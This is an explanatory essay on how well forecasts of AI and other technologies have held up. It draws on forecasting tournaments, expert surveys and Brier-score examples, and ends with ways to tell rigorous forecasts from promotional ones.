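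Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came closer than most. Their 1967 book on the year 2000 listed 100 technical innovations as very likely and added that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. About 45% came true, according to a review by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Their confidence was explicit and far too high. The computing and communications forecasts on the list did much better, with about 80% correct, as Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

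### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of AI forecasts is less helpful than its reputation suggests. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that more than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

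In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. They thought the column identified experts, but it recorded how each person had reached a date. Their comparison was therefore between predictions based on expert authority and all other predictions, including those based on models and arguments. Grace could find the mistake because they had published their data.

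Even a correct comparison wouldn't have measured accuracy. Most of the dates hadn't arrived, and two groups can agree and both be right.

AI researchers did well on a set of nearer milestones. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would be able to do things such as write a high-school history essay. By 2023 they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges, about as many as good forecasters should expect from 12. (AI still couldn't beat people at the video game Angry Birds.)

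### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct test of forecasts about AI began in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters by 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

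By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
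| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were off by much more. There were already signs of this in a smaller contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated benchmark scores. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

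Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

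All the participants had to give numbers and dates, and they read criticism from people who disagreed. Since nobody forecast without these markers, the tournament can't show how much they help. It does show that forecasts can have several of the markers and still be badly wrong about AI.

The institute also checked whether people who did better on the short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy in predicting 2024 can't settle whether to trust the experts' 3% estimate for human extinction caused by AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

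### Four months of argument

The organizers had hoped that the experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. At the end of the tournament, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Few participants, even among the most active, had changed their minds, although the tournament paid for persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

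*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same explanation could apply to superforecasters who dismissed the risk.

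Participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the arguments were no longer fresh, and knowing teammates only by anonymous usernames. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

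The disagreement wasn't mainly about when AGI would arrive. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

A related survey shows that the explicit probabilities people give can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, the answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the effect has not been tested in that group.

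### Eighteen months in which bold forecasts did well

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

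In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared many such forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

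A different group, the 421 people who took the 2025 AI Digest survey, did better than most. They predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organizers and the group behind AI 2027.

| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
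|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest respondents | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
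| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest group's forecasts were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Forecasters in the group who expected machines to match people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

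AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone predicted. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. In November 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and Todd recalls the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissing the forecast as "pure fantasy".

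Forecasters have responded to this by raising their expectations of AI's impact. Both the experts and the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did so in the nine months before its survey of April and May 2026.

Todd's favourable view of company leaders seems to clash with AI Forecast Ledger's results, but the two treat late events differently. Todd asks roughly how late the event was, while the ledger counts a forecast as wrong if the event is a month late. As of August 2026, the ledger had graded five prominent AI forecasts and counted only one as a hit, a forecast of the gold-medal result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

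The choice of deadline can decide who looks better. Imagine an AI ability that arrives after 12 months. An executive gave it a 90% chance within six months and 95% within 18, while a superforecaster gave it 5% and 20%. Their Brier scores would be:

| Deadline | Executive | Superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| 18 months | 0.0025 | 0.64 |

On average the superforecaster would still do slightly better. But someone deciding whether to retrain for a new job over the next two years would have been much better off listening to the executive.

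### Why were careful forecasters too slow?

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and the history of AI gave them good reasons for caution. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Starting from failed predictions like his protects forecasters from most hype but makes them slow to recognize real change. The same habit explains why "no change" did so well on the tournament's other questions.

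Todd thinks he also misread how benchmark scores grow. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If an AI's score goes from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 64% two years later, whereas adding two points for each further half-year gives only 12%. Doubling can't continue near the top of a test, and the AI Digest group erred slightly in the other direction on SWE-bench Verified, which some of them expected to be nearly solved.

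Revenue was harder to forecast accurately, even with the correct kind of curve. Many AI Digest respondents assumed that it would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

Unlike outsiders, company leaders had seen unreleased models and internal sales figures, and they knew how much computing power they had ordered. Some of their forecasts therefore partly described what was already happening. They could also help make a forecast come true, for example by telling their engineers to use AI for nearly all their code. Their short-range forecasts deserve to be taken seriously for these reasons. But the advantage shrinks for later dates, and it doesn't extend to subjects such as jobs or medicine, where other people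 decide what happens.

Luck is another explanation. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible. Like a crash for people who always predict one, the continued faster trend made people who always predict fast progress look wise.

Todd's 18 months also contain much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the outcomes all depend on the same thing. The four AI questions in the tournament show how much this matters. The experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the combined evidence in the experts' favour would be:

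2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1

But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four. If one cause explains every outcome, the results together are little more evidence than a single one, perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. That is some reason to prefer the experts on AI, though not an overwhelming one.

### Promoters of hydrogen were wrong

The tournament also asked about climate technology, where both groups made the opposite mistake. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, one-sixtieth of what the experts had forecast.

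The experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, so AI's recent record doesn't show that the boldest forecasts are usually best.

Computing also stood out in Albright's review of the 1967 forecasts, which suggests that the difference may be old. One plausible reason is that computing has followed unusually steady exponential trends for decades, while hydrogen plants need land, permits and customers, and improve only as fast as people build more of them. Readers would therefore do better to check how earlier promises in the same field turned out than to discount every promoter's claims equally. Even that is a rough guide, because promises about AI itself had a poor record until recently.

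### When promoters copy the markers

If readers start to reward the markers, more people will include them, even people who have done none of the work, and the markers will become less informative. Suppose half of all claims are rigorous, and that 80% of the rigorous claims and 20% of the promotional ones include a stated probability. A claim that includes one then has an 80% chance of being rigorous. If promoters notice and start including a probability in 70% of their claims, that chance falls to 53%, only slightly above the 50% chance for a claim picked at random.

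Anyone can easily add a decimal point or a paragraph of caveats to a forecast, and AI systems can now write a fluent account of causes for almost any conclusion in seconds. Finding friendly reviewers takes a little more effort. However, every marker has a version that is harder to fake.

| Marker | Cheap imitation | Version that is costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and conditions | "83.7%" for a vague event | Scored forecasts on questions that somebody else wrote |
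| Mechanism | A fluent story | A step that outsiders can measure within a year |
| Uncertainty | A general caveat | A range narrow enough to be wrong |
| Updating rules | A promise to follow the evidence | A dated note of the new estimate for each possible result |
| Red-teaming | Reviewers who already agree | Critics whom somebody else picks, with access to the data and the right to publish |

The versions that are hard to fake work because a bluffer can expect to lose by them. Suppose someone privately gives each of 20 independent events a 30% chance but announces 90% for all of them. If the 30% is right, the bluffer has less than a 1% chance of getting a better Brier score than a colleague who announces 30%.

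A scored record can still mislead if the forecaster controls what goes into it. A promoter could open 32 anonymous accounts, cover every combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions, and advertise the one account with a perfect record. Easy questions also produce good scores. So a record is most informative when it includes every forecast the person made, covers questions that other people also answered, and provides a simple trend line for comparison.

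A good record can also become something to sell. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' predictions to clients. In 2026 it objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is much more nuanced than the institute's blog post. The company may well be right, and anyone can compare the two documents, but it has an obvious interest in the answer. Its forecasters also face growing competition. Alexander thinks that even general-purpose AI models will match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026.

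Publishing data and methods is probably the most useful of the costly signals, because critics can check the work without waiting for the outcome. It let Grace find the mistake in the study of AI dates, and it let titotal criticize the model behind AI 2027 in detail. Even if a promoter publishes everything to look rigorous, critics can still use the material to check the forecast.

Scoring is weakest for distant dates. A founder who plans to sell shares in 2027 has little to lose from a wrong prediction about 2035, however precisely it is worded. Investors could ask for a second forecast of something the company should achieve by the end of 2026 if it is on course.
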